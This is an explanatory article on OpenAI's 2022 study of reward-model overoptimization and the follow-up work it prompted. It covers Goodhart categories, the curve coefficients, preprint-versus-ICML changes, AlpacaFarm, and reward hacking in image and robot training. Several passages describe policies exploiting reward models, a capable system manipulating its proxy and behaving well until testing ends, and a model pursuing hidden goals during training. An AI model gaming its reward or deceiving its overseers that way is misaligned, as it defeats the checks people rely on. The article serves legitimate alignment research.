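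Heavy tails don't seem to be the usual problem. *Catastrophic Goodhart*, which grew out of that post, found that Starling 7B, an open reward model, gave approximately normally distributed scores to 16,000 short texts from a Llama chat model. The paper also extends a consequence of the 2022 formula to other light-tailed noise. If the noise is independent and the true value has no upper limit, selecting harder raises the expected true value without limit. The tests used different reward models from the 2022 study, and light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed errors but don't prove them. Still, the results give some support to the decision to look for a cause other than independent noise.

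### Answers unlike the training data

Gao and colleagues treat extremal Goodhart as a failure of the reward model on answers unlike those in its training data. Suppose longer answers are always better in that data. The proxy may learn to reward length without limit. Optimization then produces answers longer than any in the data, and at some point the extra length stops helping while the proxy score still rises. The researchers had seen this happen in other experiments with InstructGPT's prompts, where optimized policies wrote very long answers even when people would have preferred short ones.

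Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimization produces answers unlike those the reward model was trained on. "Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" suggests that this failure accounts for most of β, the coefficient that bends the gold reward curve down. On this interpretation, β declines smoothly as proxy reward models get larger because larger models' judgments hold up better on unfamiliar answers.

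Best-of-n sampling could go outside the range of the proxies' training data even though it only selects among answers from the policy that supplied that data. The 90,000 comparisons contain at most 180,000 answers, spread over many prompts, while the best of 60,000 is an extremely rare answer to a single prompt. *Goodhart Taxonomy* allows for this. Very high proxy values are so rare that they can accompany poor results without weakening the overall correlation much.

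Garrabrant's mathematical example of the extremal kind is a case of best-of-n. It uses two correlated normal variables, a proxy and a goal, and excludes all points beyond a certain distance from the center. At first, drawing more points and keeping the one with the highest proxy value also raises the goal value. With enough draws, the selected point approaches the edge of the permitted region, and the point on the edge with the highest proxy value has only an average goal value. The goal value therefore rises and then falls, roughly as the gold score does in the study.

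The gradual decline in the study's curves is a clue to which type of extremal failure might be involved. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two types. In "model insufficiency", someone learns a simplified relationship that is nearly right over the observed range but gets steadily less accurate beyond it, as when a straight line approximates a curve. In a "change in regime", the relationship itself changes at some boundary. The length example belongs to the first type, which would naturally produce a smooth curve. But abrupt failures could also produce a smooth curve after averaging if they occurred at a different point for each prompt.

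The case for reading β this way rests mostly on elimination. Independent, well-behaved noise cannot lower the gold score, so the drop must have another cause, and unfamiliar answers are a plausible one. But the 2022 study did not measure how unfamiliar the optimized answers were, or whether the proxy's errors grew with unfamiliarity. A theoretical paper, *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026), supports the mechanism in principle. It splits the reward into a true part and a spurious part, and gives an example in which the reward predicts acceptable answers well in training but optimizing it makes acceptable answers less common in use. The example requires the relationship between the two parts to change after training.

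Retraining the reward model on the optimized policy's own answers partially tests the extremal reading, since those answers are then no longer unfamiliar. The four rounds of retraining by Wolf and colleagues reduced overoptimization, as that reading would predict. But they got the best results by combining the comparisons from every round, so the later reward models had more data as well as more relevant data. More data should also reduce ordinary noise, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

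### Causal and adversarial failures

The preprint's example of causal Goodhart also concerns length. Perhaps informative answers tend to be both long and good, but length itself does not improve quality. A proxy may still learn to reward length, and optimizing against it then produces longer answers that are no better.

Gao and colleagues saw the causal kind as a generalization of the regressional kind and expected it to look much the same in their data. In both, part of the gain in proxy score comes from something that does not improve the answer, so the gold score rises more slowly than the proxy score. The experiment recorded average gold scores, average proxy scores and KL, which don't show why the two scores differ. To identify a causal failure, researchers would have to change one feature of an answer, for example by padding it without adding information, and measure how each score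 changes. Stiennon and colleagues ran a test of this kind with "What should I do?"

According to Garrabrant's original definition, causal Goodhart disappears when someone only selects cases with a high proxy value and does not intervene to raise it. The preprint leaves out this distinction. Best-of-n only selects among answers from an unchanged policy, so if informative answers tend to be long, choosing long ones still tends to find informative ones, although length is a noisy guide. Manheim and Garrabrant therefore class such cases as regressional or extremal. PPO changes the policy and could train it to write long answers that are not informative, so the length example can strictly be causal only for reinforcement learning. This might contribute to the differences between the two methods' curves, but the study did not test it.

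Adversarial Goodhart requires the policy to actively manipulate the proxy. "Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" describes this as unlikely in models as weak as the ones it studied. It says more capable systems might one day manipulate the proxy, possibly with sudden changes that break the paper's trends, and so advises caution in extrapolating its curves.

Garrabrant's later work with Abram Demski, *Embedded Agency* (2019), supports this warning by suggesting that the four kinds tend to appear at successively higher levels of optimization, in the order regressional, causal, extremal and adversarial. An adversary also has reason to behave well until testing is over. A curve fitted to weak policies might therefore show no sign of a failure that would dominate with stronger ones. The advance prediction for best-of-n does not address this risk, because it was tested on more sampling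 from the same kind of policy.

### What α can and cannot measure

The coefficient α is the slope of the straight part of the gold curve. In the preprint, Gao and colleagues interpreted the gap between α and the proxy's slope as the amount of regressional Goodhart. Under the regressional model, if the proxy score rises linearly with d, and the gold score would rise linearly but less steeply if nothing else went wrong, the difference between the two slopes shows how much optimization goes into noise.

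For example, if the proxy score rises by 1.0 for each unit of d and α is 0.7, the gap is 0.3. According to the formula, the gold score accounts for 70% of the proxy's variance and noise for 30%.

This reading works only if the proxy has a single slope. "Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" describes the proxy scores as roughly linear in d when introducing it, but also reports that a linear fit did not work well for best-of-n. If the proxy's slope changes with d, the gap changes too, and no single number can measure the amount of regressional Goodhart.

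Normally distributed scores should give a nearly straight line. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a limit on gains that grows with the square root of KL, without using the Goodhart categories. For best-of-n on normal scores, the average gain per unit of d is 1.30 standard deviations at n = 10 and 1.33 at n = 1,000, so the line bends slightly upward. The study's proxy curves instead bent slightly downward, so the scores did not behave quite like the normal variables in the formula. One possible cause is repeated answers, which add to the calculated KL without adding new answers to choose from.

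The gap also depends on the scale of the proxy scores. In the example with equal variances, halving every proxy score would not change which answers win or their gold scores, but a proxy gain of 1 would then mean an expected gold gain of 1, and the gap would vanish. *Embedded Agency* notes that an estimate which allows for noise removes this predictable disappointment but does not necessarily lead to better choices. Gao and colleagues had already rescaled their proxies to match the gold model's preferences on held-out pairs, so their scores may include some of the correction for noise. If so, the remaining gap is a poor measure of how much noise there was.

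The reading has further problems in reinforcement learning. In the curve R = d(α − β ln d), α is the gold score at d = 1, where the logarithm is zero, rather than the initial slope. Below d = 1 the logarithm is negative, so the β term raises the gold score. The term meant to represent failure on unfamiliar answers would then raise the score where answers are most familiar to the proxy. The formula's known weakness near the starting point explains part of this, but the way it divides the score between α and β is also a problem.

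That division depends on the unit of KL. Researchers could measure KL in bits, which use logarithms to base 2, instead of nats. This would multiply every value of d by 1.2 without changing the policy or its answers. If D = 1.2d, then ln d = ln D − 0.18, and the same curve becomes

R = d(α + 0.18β − β ln D)

With the earlier invented values of α = 0.45 and β = 0.15, the linear part grows by 6%, from 0.45d to about 0.48d, and the logarithmic part falls by the same amount, so the gold scores stay the same. A physical or statistical effect such as noise should not change with the unit of measurement. The best-of-n curve does not have this problem, because its linear part at any point is the same in every unit.

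The results for proxy size are also hard to reconcile with this reading. Larger proxies predict the gold model's choices better, so they should contain less noise. But in reinforcement learning, a single value of α fit the results for every proxy size. The amount of noise could still have varied, but only if the proxy's own slope varied too.

### Whether the effects can be separated

When Gao announced the paper on LessWrong, a commenter objected to its interpretation of the coefficients and saw no reason why Goodhart effects should separate so neatly. Gao, posting as leogao, replied that at least one part of regressional Goodhart, the noise that satisfies the formula's assumptions, separates cleanly, but agreed that "the rest is a bit blurry".

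The objection is a good one, because noise that depends even slightly on quality can produce effects that the preprint attributes to β. In an example from the discussion of Thomas and Kwa's post, true quality follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. Answers within one standard deviation of the average get normal noise with a standard deviation of 2, and all other answers get none. The noise averages zero at every level of quality and has no heavy tails. Yet answers with a proxy score above 1 have an average quality of 0.74, while those with a score above 4 average 0.32, because the highest scores come mostly from mediocre answers with large errors. Quality falls even though nothing has changed since the proxy's training, and whether to call the cause regressional or extremal is largely a matter of definition.

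The categories had drawn criticism before the study used them. *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, a reply to *Goodhart Taxonomy*, called the adversarial category too broad to be very useful and doubted that the regressional one was part of what the original law described. It also noted that most of the categories have statistical definitions, while the adversarial one depends on agents and their goals, though it considered this less of a problem on reflection. Categories defined in such different ways need not correspond to separate terms in an equation.

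In the same LessWrong discussion, Gao also classified the errors by where they arise. The reward model is less reliable on answers unlike its training data, it captures even its training data imperfectly, and the data may not reflect what people actually want. The 2022 experiment includes the first two problems and excludes the third by design. This division may be easier to test, because researchers can change each source of error more or less directly, for instance by collecting comparisons of new answers or more comparisons of familiar ones.

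Gao and colleagues chose their formulas first and then used the Goodhart categories to interpret them. In the announcement, Gao called the links "initial correspondences" and suggested that deeper theoretical reasons for the formulas may exist. The regressional model implies that the gold score rises in proportion to the proxy score, but the extremal account does not imply a parabola for best-of-n or a logarithm for reinforcement learning. The same account would have applied if some other curve with a rise and a fall had fitted better. The good fit of the curves is therefore not evidence for the interpretation of their coefficients.

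The announcement predicts that repeated retraining should reduce extremal Goodhart but not regressional Goodhart. The claim about regressional Goodhart only restates the assumption that α stays constant from round to round. If a new reward model had less noise because it had learned from more comparisons, α could improve and the prediction would fail. In the conference version of the paper, Gao and colleagues kept the regressional formula and the interpretation of α, but left out their discussion of the other three categories, including the interpretation of β.

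## From arXiv preprint to ICML 2023

The paper's arXiv preprint and ICML version came out nine months apart with the same title, abstract, experiments, and results. They differ in some of the interpretation and several warnings. The largest difference is that the ICML version leaves out the preprint's discussion of Goodhart's law.

### Publication and first readers

Gao and colleagues released the paper on October 19, 2022, on the preprint server arXiv and on OpenAI's website. They then announced it on LessWrong at 00:20 UTC on October 20, still the afternoon of the 19th in California. The announcement also appeared on the Alignment Forum, a related site for AI alignment research.

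Gao, who posts as leogao, also used the announcement as a job advertisement, inviting messages from people interested in combining alignment theory with experiments on large language models. The topics included Goodhart's law, inner alignment (whether a trained model pursues the goal it was trained on) and "eliciting latent knowledge", or ELK (getting a model to report what it knows, even when people cannot check). The preprint's discussion section ends with a similar hope that the paper will help bridge conceptual and empirical alignment research, a sentence omitted from the conference version.

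In September 2026 the post had 103 points and 13 comments, which put it 26th in a ranking of LessWrong posts from October 2022. The top post in that ranking had 499 points. *October 2022 News* (2022), the Gwern.net newsletter, also included the paper among its AI links.

### Questions about the KL penalty

Several comments on LessWrong concerned the KL penalty. In the study, runs with a penalty reached higher proxy scores than runs without one at the same KL, but their gold scores were the same. One reader found this odd and argued that it could not hold for every proxy. A very large proxy trained on a lot of data would score answers almost exactly as the gold model does. If the penalty still raised the proxy score at a given KL, it would have to raise the gold score too, and would no longer be equivalent to early stopping.

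The authors guess that the policy exploits the proxy's errors during the extra steps of a penalized run. If so, the extra proxy score would disappear as the proxy improved, and the equivalence would still hold. Repeating the experiment with increasingly better proxies could show which explanation is right, but the published test of the penalty used only one size of proxy.

Another reader proposed stopping an unpenalized run at the same KL where a penalized policy had settled, then measuring the divergence between the two policies. Two policies can be equally far from their starting point and still far from each other. The authors did not have this measurement, so their claim of equivalence covers only the average gold score. The answers themselves could still differ in style or content.

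The same reader asked whether the curves would look similar with entropy, a measure of how varied a policy's output is, on the horizontal axis. The authors expected similar curves but a worse fit. In their experience, entropy falls roughly linearly during training but fluctuates more than KL.

A third commenter asked why the study measured optimization with KL, which is not a true distance, instead of model size or the number of training episodes. The authors replied that earlier work had used KL and that they did not particularly need a true distance. The preprint nevertheless uses "KL distance" throughout, which the conference version replaces with "KL divergence" or "square root KL".

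### Three gaps between a reward model and human intent

One commenter compared overoptimization to overfitting, in which a model learns accidental features of its training data. Ordinary machine learning has a gap between the training data and the data the model is later used on. Training a policy on a learned reward adds a second gap, between the reward model and the true objective. The commenter suggested that regularization, which reduces overfitting by favoring simpler models, might also be the general solution to Goodhart's law.

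leogao replied with the three sources of error mentioned earlier, calling them the "train-test gap" (unfamiliar answers), the "data-RM gap" (an imperfect fit to the training data) and the "intent-data gap" (labels that differ from what people want). The last can arise because labelers approve things that only look good. The paper's example is a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to appear to grasp a ball without grasping it.

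Gao thought regularization probably helps a lot but fails when the simplest rule that fits the training data is a bad one, or when the data itself is flawed. One of his examples was a model that learns what a human would believe instead of what is true. If labelers can judge only by what they believe, such a model may fit their labels perfectly, and making it simpler would not correct it. Another example was a model that behaves well in training while pursuing different goals. The study could not test this argument because its gold model's scores were correct by definition.

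### Publication at ICML

The paper then went to the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), whose submission deadline was January 26, 2023, three months after the preprint. Reviewing was double-blind, so submissions could not identify their authors, but the rules allowed authors to post preprints under their names.

Gao and colleagues had a poster at ICML 2023, held in Honolulu on July 23–29, 2023. Their paper is on pages 10835 to 10866 of volume 202 of the *Proceedings of Machine Learning Research*. According to Paper Copilot's *ICML 2023 Venue Overview*, the conference accepted 1,828 of 6,538 submissions, or 28%. Of the accepted papers, 155 had talks and the other 1,673 had posters.

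Schulman also gave an invited talk at the conference, *Proxy objectives in reinforcement learning from human feedback* (2023). In the abstract, Schulman describes RLHF as a series of approximations, any of which can take the result further from what people wanted. Gao gave a similar account on LessWrong. Schulman also calls a proxy objective a "locally-valid approximation", which fits the study's main result that the proxies were useful guides near the initial policy and became misleading further away.

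### What changed between the versions

| Subject | Preprint, October 2022 | Conference version, July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Goodhart categories | A discussion of each of the four | All four named, only regressional discussed |
| Meaning of β | Mostly extremal Goodhart | No interpretation |
| Adversarial Goodhart | A discussion with a warning about extrapolation, and an entry under future work | Only the entry under future work |
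| Gold model as judge | Results might not transfer to real settings | Same warning, plus a statement that the method gives only a lower bound on overoptimization |
| Reinforcement learning curve | No clear statement of when the authors chose its form | Form chosen after the authors had seen all the data |
| Threshold of about 2,000 comparisons | Contradicts other internal findings and may be an artifact | May be an artifact |
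| Effect of more training data | "less goodharting" | "less overoptimization" |
| Possible harm from future AI | "dangerous misalignment", "catastrophic outcomes" | "catastrophic misalignment", "existentially catastrophic outcomes" |

The conference version has a shorter discussion of Goodhart's law, which leaves its argument incomplete. Both versions conclude that, under the formula's assumptions, regressional Goodhart cannot explain the fall in gold score, but only the preprint names extremal Goodhart as the likely cause.

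The cut also removed the footnote in which Gao and colleagues reported overlong answers in other InstructGPT experiments. This was their only direct observation of the kind of failure they had in mind.

The ICML version also drops the preprint's claim that, in the limit of optimization, the β term leads to an unbounded loss of utility. As formulas, both curves do fall without limit as d grows. But removing the claim made the paper more accurate, because the experiments cover a finite range of KL and a fitted curve cannot show what happens far beyond it.

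Changing "goodharting" to "overoptimization" in the section on training data also improves the paper, because the experiment measured a loss of gold score but did not identify its cause. The old term remains in the passage on repeated retraining, which says that retraining does not affect any Goodharting captured by α.

### The added caveats

In the conference version, the caption to the plot of extrapolation tests explains that the researchers chose the reinforcement learning formula after seeing the whole dataset. The preprint's caption describes the best-of-n result as a true advance prediction but does not comment on the reinforcement learning result beside it, so a reader could easily assume that both curves had passed the same test.

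The statement about a lower bound matters more for anyone applying the results. The preprint already included a warning that the simulated setting might not match reality, because different reward models' scores are substantially correlated. The conference version adds that real overoptimization should be worse than the curves suggest, because the experiment doesn't capture mistakes that the two models share.

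"Lower bound" may be too strong, however. The gold model presumably differs from human judgment in ways that a small proxy may fail to learn. Optimizing against that proxy could then lower the gold score without making the answers worse for people, and the experiment would overstate the damage. Shared errors may well be the larger effect, especially when the proxy is nearly as big as the gold model, but the paper does not measure which is larger.

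### Lost warnings and possible reasons

The conference version is less cautious than the preprint in some respects. It omits the direct advice to be careful when extrapolating the curves, although it still says that adversarial Goodhart might cause sudden changes that break the trends. It also omits that other findings inside OpenAI contradicted the result about the data threshold. Without that information, the warning "It is possible that this is an artifact" is much weaker. One caption still mislabels α/2β as the peak best-of-n score.

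Neither version explains the changes. Gao and colleagues may have cut three of the Goodhart categories to save space. The formatting instructions from ICML (2022) limited the main text to eight pages at submission and nine in the final version, and a speculative discussion is easier to shorten than a description of the experiments. But appendices had no page limit, so the authors could have moved the discussion there. They may also have lost confidence in it, or reviewers may have asked for changes. The cut alone does not show that they had abandoned their interpretation of β.

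### Which version a citation refers to

The paper's arXiv page still carries the text from October 2022. dblp, a computer science index, lists the preprint under 2022 and the conference paper separately under 2023. A citation to "Gao et al. 2022" therefore normally means the preprint, and "Gao et al. 2023" the conference paper, though someone who cites the conference paper may have read the arXiv copy instead.

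Either version can be cited for the fitted formulas or the effect of proxy size, but the two differ on Goodhart's law. The claim that extremal Goodhart causes most of the decline in gold score appears only in the 2022 preprint, so citing "Gao et al. 2023" for it is a mistake. The statement about a lower bound appears only in the conference version. Section numbers do not always show which version a citation refers to, because both have a section 4.2 on the Goodhart taxonomy. The main plot of the curves is the first figure in the preprint and the second in the conference version.

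The paper's citation count also depends on whether an index combines the two records. Citation rankings still give a rough idea of its influence. In March 2026, Paper Digest's *Most Influential ICML 2023 Paper* (2026) placed it eighth among the papers from that conference, above nearly all of the 155 that had received talks. Paper Digest's *Certificate of Recognition* (2026) bases the ranking on citations in research papers and granted patents, but gives no citation count and does not explain how it treats preprints. A high rank shows that many later authors cited the paper, but not whether they used its curves or simulated judge, or mentioned it only in passing as evidence that overoptimization exists.

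## Simulated human feedback in AlpacaFarm and other open frameworks

OpenAI kept its gold reward model private, so outside researchers who wanted a simulated judge needed another one. In May 2023, seven months after the preprint, a group based mainly at Stanford University released AlpacaFarm, a set of tools for developing RLHF methods without paying human labelers. Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) propose comparing methods on simulated preferences and then training only the best ones on human labels. They use a pool of commercial language models as the judge and deliberately flip a quarter of the labels it produces for training.

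### Thirteen annotators and a coin toss

The pool has 13 simulated annotators. Five run on GPT-4, four on ChatGPT and four on Davinci003, an earlier OpenAI model. Their prompts differ in format and examples, and two of the GPT-4 prompts tell the model to prefer long or short answers. The models sample their verdicts with some randomness, so an annotator can give different verdicts on the same pair. For training labels, the simulator flips 25% of the verdicts at random to imitate people's inconsistency.

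The flips also save money, because the simulator assigns half of the labels by coin toss without querying a model. Half of these random labels contradict the ones the pool would have given. Only the labels not set by coin toss need a paid query, which cuts the price per 1,000 comparisons from $12 to $6, compared with about $300 for crowdworkers. Eight precise overoptimization curves need 240,000 comparisons, which would cost $72,000 with crowdworkers and about $2,900 with the unflipped pool that AlpacaFarm uses for evaluation.

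Random flips weaken preferences without reversing them. If the pool prefers answer A with probability p, the training label favors A with probability

0.75p + 0.25(1 − p) = 0.25 + 0.5p

AlpacaFarm randomly flips 25% of its simulated preference labels, which turns a 90% preference into 70% and a 60% preference into 55%. A reward model could still learn which answer the simulated annotators prefer if it had unlimited data. With limited data, halving the preferred answer's lead means that a close preference takes about four times as many labels to detect, and a clear one takes even more. By this rough measure, AlpacaFarm's 10,000 comparisons are worth at most 2,500 without flipping. Gao and colleagues had found more overoptimization with less data, so flipping labels should also increase overoptimization.

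### How it differs from one gold model

| | Gold model of 2022 | AlpacaFarm |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | One reward model | 13 annotators on three commercial models |
| Verdict | A score for any single answer | A choice between two answers |
| Training labels | No noise | 25% flipped |
| Quality of a policy | Average gold score | Win rate against Davinci003 on 805 instructions |
| Amount of optimization | KL divergence or proxy score | Proxy score |
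| Comparison with people | None | Same methods trained and evaluated with human labels |

The gold model is better for fitting curves. Because it always gives the same response the same score, a fall in the gold score must come from the proxy's errors. But the gold model cannot show how disagreement among labelers affects training, and the 2022 experiment had no human results for comparison.

AlpacaFarm can address both of those questions. Its judges also come from different model families than the LLaMA 7B policies and reward models they evaluate, so they may share fewer mistakes with the proxy. But Dubois and colleagues found that the simulated annotators favored whichever answer came first, as well as answers from the model they ran on. Randomizing the order dealt with the first bias, and all methods used the same training data to limit the effect of the second. Readers cannot estimate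 α and β from the published plots, which show win rates against proxy scores and leave out KL.

### Does the simulator agree with people?

Before any labels were flipped, the pool of simulated annotators matched the majority verdict of three crowdworkers on 65% of individual pairs, about as often as another crowdworker did (66%). Flipping labels reduces the pool's expected agreement to about 57.5%. Both people and the pool tended to prefer longer answers (62% of the time for people and 64% for the pool) and answers containing lists (69% and 63%).

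A more demanding test compares how methods rank when researchers train and evaluate them on simulated feedback with how they rank when researchers use human feedback throughout. Dubois and colleagues report a Spearman rank correlation of 0.98, where 1 means identical rankings. They count eleven methods, but their results table gives both win rates for only ten, which are enough to reproduce the correlation.

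Four of the ten are outside models, such as GPT-4 and the untuned LLaMA 7B, which the researchers evaluated but did not train. These models test only the simulated evaluation. They also include the best and worst systems, which are easy to put in order. Without them the correlation is 0.94, based on six methods:

| Method | Simulated win rate | Human win rate |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 46.8% | 55.1% |
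| Best-of-1,024 | 45.0% | 50.7% |
| Expert iteration (training on best-of-n winners) | 41.9% | 45.7% |
| Imitation of 52,000 demonstrations | 39.2% | 40.7% |
| Imitation of 10,000 demonstrations | 36.7% | 44.3% |
| Imitation of the preferred answer in each pair | 36.6% | 37.9% |

The two rankings disagree only on the two methods that imitate demonstrations, which use no preference labels. The other four methods ranked in the same order with both kinds of feedback, which would happen by chance one time in 24. This is encouraging but modest evidence for a simulator of preference training. The simulated gap between PPO and best-of-n is also only 1.8 points, about the standard error of a single win rate.

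The simulator predicts how methods rank better than it predicts which settings work best for them. PPO worked best with a KL penalty coefficient of 0.02 on human labels and 0.002 on simulated ones. Dubois and colleagues attribute this to the different scales of the reward models' scores, so a developer would have to tune the penalty again when switching to human labels.

### Overoptimization and label noise

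In section 4.3, Dubois and colleagues compared PPO, best-of-n and expert iteration under three judges: people, the noisy pool and a single GPT-4 prompt that always gives the same verdict on the same pair of answers. They increased the number of PPO steps or sampled answers and plotted the win rate against the proxy score.

With human labels, the win rate rose with the proxy score and then fell. The noisy pool produced the same pattern at lower win rates. In the version Dubois and colleagues published at NeurIPS, the plotted win rates range from roughly 40% to 55% for people and 35% to 45% for the pool. PPO did best after 40 to 80 steps of a 390-step run, and best-of-n did best at about 16 samples, which is a KL divergence of 1.8 nats by the usual formula.

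With the single GPT-4 prompt, the win rate kept rising, from around 30% to 50%. Best-of-1,024 beat PPO by a wide margin, the reverse of the human result. A researcher using this judge would have chosen the wrong method and optimized it for too long, even though the prompt's judgments matched human judgments about as often as the pool's did.

Dubois and colleagues suspected that inconsistent labels increased overoptimization by making the reward model worse. They measured inconsistency by how often one verdict differed from the majority of three others from the same kind of judge. They separately used best-of-n to test the pool of simulated annotators without flipped labels.

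| Source of training labels | Disagreement with majority | Overoptimization observed |
|---|---|---|
| Single GPT-4 prompt | 0.10 | No |
| 13 annotators, no flips | 0.26 | No |
| Crowdworkers | 0.35 | Yes |
| 13 annotators, 25% flips | 0.43 | Yes |

Overoptimization was strongest when the researchers combined the pool of simulated annotators with label flips. It also seemed to appear when they added flips to the single GPT-4 prompt, but the pool alone was not enough to produce it. The conference version of AlpacaFarm attributes most of the effect to the flips.

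However, the simulated curves resemble the human ones partly because Dubois and colleagues tuned the simulator to reproduce the overoptimization already seen in human data. They tried flipping 0%, 17.5%, 25% and 35% of the labels, and chose 25% because it was the lowest rate that produced overoptimization. At that rate, the simulator is less consistent than the crowdworkers.

Random flips are also a crude model of human disagreement, because they reverse obvious choices as often as close ones, while people presumably disagree more on the close ones. The random labels that Gao and colleagues tried and dropped were more realistic in this respect, because close pairs got the unexpected label more often than clear ones. People can also share a bias, which adding labelers does not average out.

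Longer answers do not fully explain the human result either. Before preference training, the policy's answers averaged 278 characters. The average rose to 683 after 40 steps of PPO on human labels, but by 200 steps, well past the peak in quality, it had dropped to 496. If the policy had followed the length example that Gao and colleagues used for extremal Goodhart, its answers would have kept getting longer, so something else must have gone wrong late in this run.

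### What AlpacaFarm credits to the 2022 study

In section 4.3, Dubois and colleagues cite the 2022 preprint to explain that overoptimization happens because the proxy is an imperfect estimate of the true reward. They cite it again in an appendix for the fact that policies can exploit a reward model. They do not credit it with the idea of a simulated judge. Their discussion of earlier work on simulated feedback covers Anthropic's Constitutional AI, which trains models on AI feedback, but not the preprint's gold model.

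The 2022 study found overoptimization without label noise, which appears to contradict AlpacaFarm's finding that it occurred only with noise. The most likely explanation is that noise is only one of several causes of a bad proxy. Most of the 2022 proxies were far smaller than their gold model. AlpacaFarm's proxies had about 7 billion parameters, so they could probably learn consistent GPT-4 preferences well enough that the win rate did not fall during the test. It might still have fallen with more optimization, since best-of-1,024 reaches only 5.9 nats. An open replication with smaller proxies, *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, found overoptimization both with and without flipped labels.

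The AlpacaFarm result therefore shows that label noise can make overoptimization start earlier, but not that overoptimization requires noise.

The noisy simulator is useful for choosing a method, but its labels are poor training data for a model that people will use. When crowdworkers evaluated the final policies, PPO trained on the noisy pool's labels won 43% of comparisons, slightly less than the 44% for the policy it started from. PPO trained on the consistent GPT-4 labels won 50%, and PPO trained on human labels won 55%.

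### Parts for an open gold-model experiment

Academic groups could also use AlpacaFarm's components without its simulated annotators. To repeat the 2022 experiment, a group needs instructions, a starting policy, code for best-of-n and PPO, and a gold model larger than its proxies. AlpacaFarm supplied 10,000 demonstrations for training the starting policy, 10,000 instructions with preference labels, 20,000 unlabeled instructions for reinforcement learning, and 2,000 for validation. Keeping these sets separate prevents groups from testing a policy on the examples it learned from.

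Dubois and colleagues trained the gold model, a 7-billion-parameter reward model, on the 10,000 preference pairs that crowdworkers had labeled for about $3,000. It was released on May 24, 2023, according to the upload history of tatsu-lab's *alpaca-farm-reward-model-human-wdiff* (2023). The model was slightly larger than OpenAI's gold model, and anyone could download it and use it to label as many pairs as they liked.

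Like OpenAI's gold model, this one only approximates what people want. Its training labels came from a small group of crowdworkers who often disagreed and tended to prefer long answers. AlpacaFarm's experiments with human feedback show that policies can overoptimize a reward model trained on such labels.

### A large model as teacher in "Let's Verify Step by Step"

Also in May 2023, an OpenAI team that included Schulman used a large reward model to label data for smaller ones (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023, *Let's Verify Step by Step*). The team wanted to know whether a reward model for mathematics learns better from feedback on every step of a solution or only on the whole solution. Comparing their main models, built on GPT-4, was not a fair test, because the step-by-step model had learned from a smaller set of solutions, which the researchers had chosen because they were convincing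 but wrong.

A fair comparison required many matched datasets, and human labels for all of them would have cost too much. The team therefore labeled them with the large step-by-step model, which had been trained on about 800,000 human labels. The small models trained on those labels had used about 200 times less computing power than the large one in their initial training.

The large model estimated the probability that each step was wrong, and any step above 20% counted as an error. For step-by-step feedback, the small model received the labels up to the first error. For whole-solution feedback, it received only a single label for whether the large model had accepted every step. For the third kind of feedback, the label came from an automatic check of the final answer. All three kinds used the same solutions, between 1 and 200 per problem.

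For each test problem, each small model then picked the solution it rated highest out of 500. The models trained on step-by-step feedback picked correct solutions more often at every dataset size. The simulated labeler also let the team test the strategy of choosing convincing wrong solutions, which they estimated made the data about 2.6 times as efficient.

Lightman and colleagues write that the 2022 study used "a gold-standard reward model to replace human feedback" and that their approach is similar. However, they used their large model only to supply training labels, and compared the small models by automatically checking final answers. This check could reveal errors in the large model's labels if they led to wrong answers, whereas in the 2022 study the gold model's mistakes counted as correct.

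The project's main reward models showed slight signs of overoptimization, although the project was not designed to measure it and the model that wrote the solutions never trained against a reward model. On the easiest problems, the reward model trained on whole solutions did slightly worse when it had more solutions to choose from, because the larger pool contained wrong solutions that it rated highly. The step-by-step reward model did not have this problem.

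### Judges for images and robots

Image generation research has adopted the other half of the design, using an outside judge to score the optimized output. *DiT-Reward* (2026) trains an image generator with reinforcement learning against a new reward model and, in a matched run, against an existing one, HPSv3. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash score the images from both runs. Reward hacking, where the generator exploits flaws in its reward model, emerged at a similar stage in each run, and the comparison uses step 1,020 as a common threshold. Two judges from different companies offer some protection against the errors of either one, which a single gold model cannot offer.

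*GARDO* (2025) instead checks its image generators with reward models not used in training. A standard method with a KL penalty raised scores on its proxy, HPSv2, but added unwanted details to the images. *GARDO*'s method kept visual quality high and scored higher on the unseen reward models. But those models are also proxies and may share some of HPSv2's mistakes.

Robotics researchers can sometimes do without a gold model, because a physics simulator records what happened. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CRITICHACK*, used a simulator to look for failures that an average score can hide. They trained a robot controller to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, using rewards from Robometer, a model that scores success from camera images. Success rose 10.2 percentage points from 17.2%, but the share of attempts that failed by opening the wrong drawer rose 10.9 points from 14.1%. When the simulator's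 record of task completion served as the reward, success rose 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures rose only 1.6, which is within the margin of error.

Luo and colleagues cite the 2022 study and argue that its usual warning sign, a falling gold score, would miss this problem, since the success rate was rising. Their explanation starts from the policy that best balances reward against a KL penalty:

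new probability ∝ old probability × e^(reward/λ)

In an invented example with λ = 0.5, successes get a reward of 0.60, wrong-drawer failures 0.55 and all other failures 0.10. Applied to the measured starting rates, these values raise successes from 17% to 31% and wrong-drawer failures from 14% to 23%, while other failures become less common. Wrong-drawer failures increase even though the reward model correctly ranks success highest.

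Luo and colleagues also used the rule to predict failures before training. In a second task, where the robot had to stack a particular cube, they predicted which of three arrangements would make it stack the wrong one more often. In the arrangement they picked, wrong-cube stacks rose from 20% to 69% of attempts, and they did not rise in the other two.

The drawer result carried over to a physical robot. In 120 trials per condition, wrong-drawer failures rose from 8.3% before training to 24.2% after training with Robometer, while success rose from 10.8% to 17.5%. The researchers then changed the reward by editing the images so that objects not named in the instruction appeared in their original positions. Robometer could no longer reward the robot for moving the wrong drawer, and on the physical robot, policies trained this way chose the wrong drawer in 10.8% of trials and succeeded in 18.3%.

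## Ensembles of reward models tested in the same setup

Gao and colleagues found that larger reward models and more comparisons both reduce overoptimization. Another option is to train several reward models and combine their scores, in the hope that they make different mistakes. When Gao announced the study on LessWrong, a reader asked whether ten reward models with 10 million parameters each would do better than one with 100 million. Gao had run few such experiments and was not confident, but guessed that the ten would do "a lot worse" if each simply learned from a different split or shuffling of the data. Gao's only stated reason was that ensembling "doesn't seem to work very well", though Gao added that a more elaborate version might.

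A year later, Thomas Coste, Usman Anwar and colleagues tested ensembles in an open copy of the 2022 experiment. Their paper, *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, appeared at the ICLR conference in 2024.

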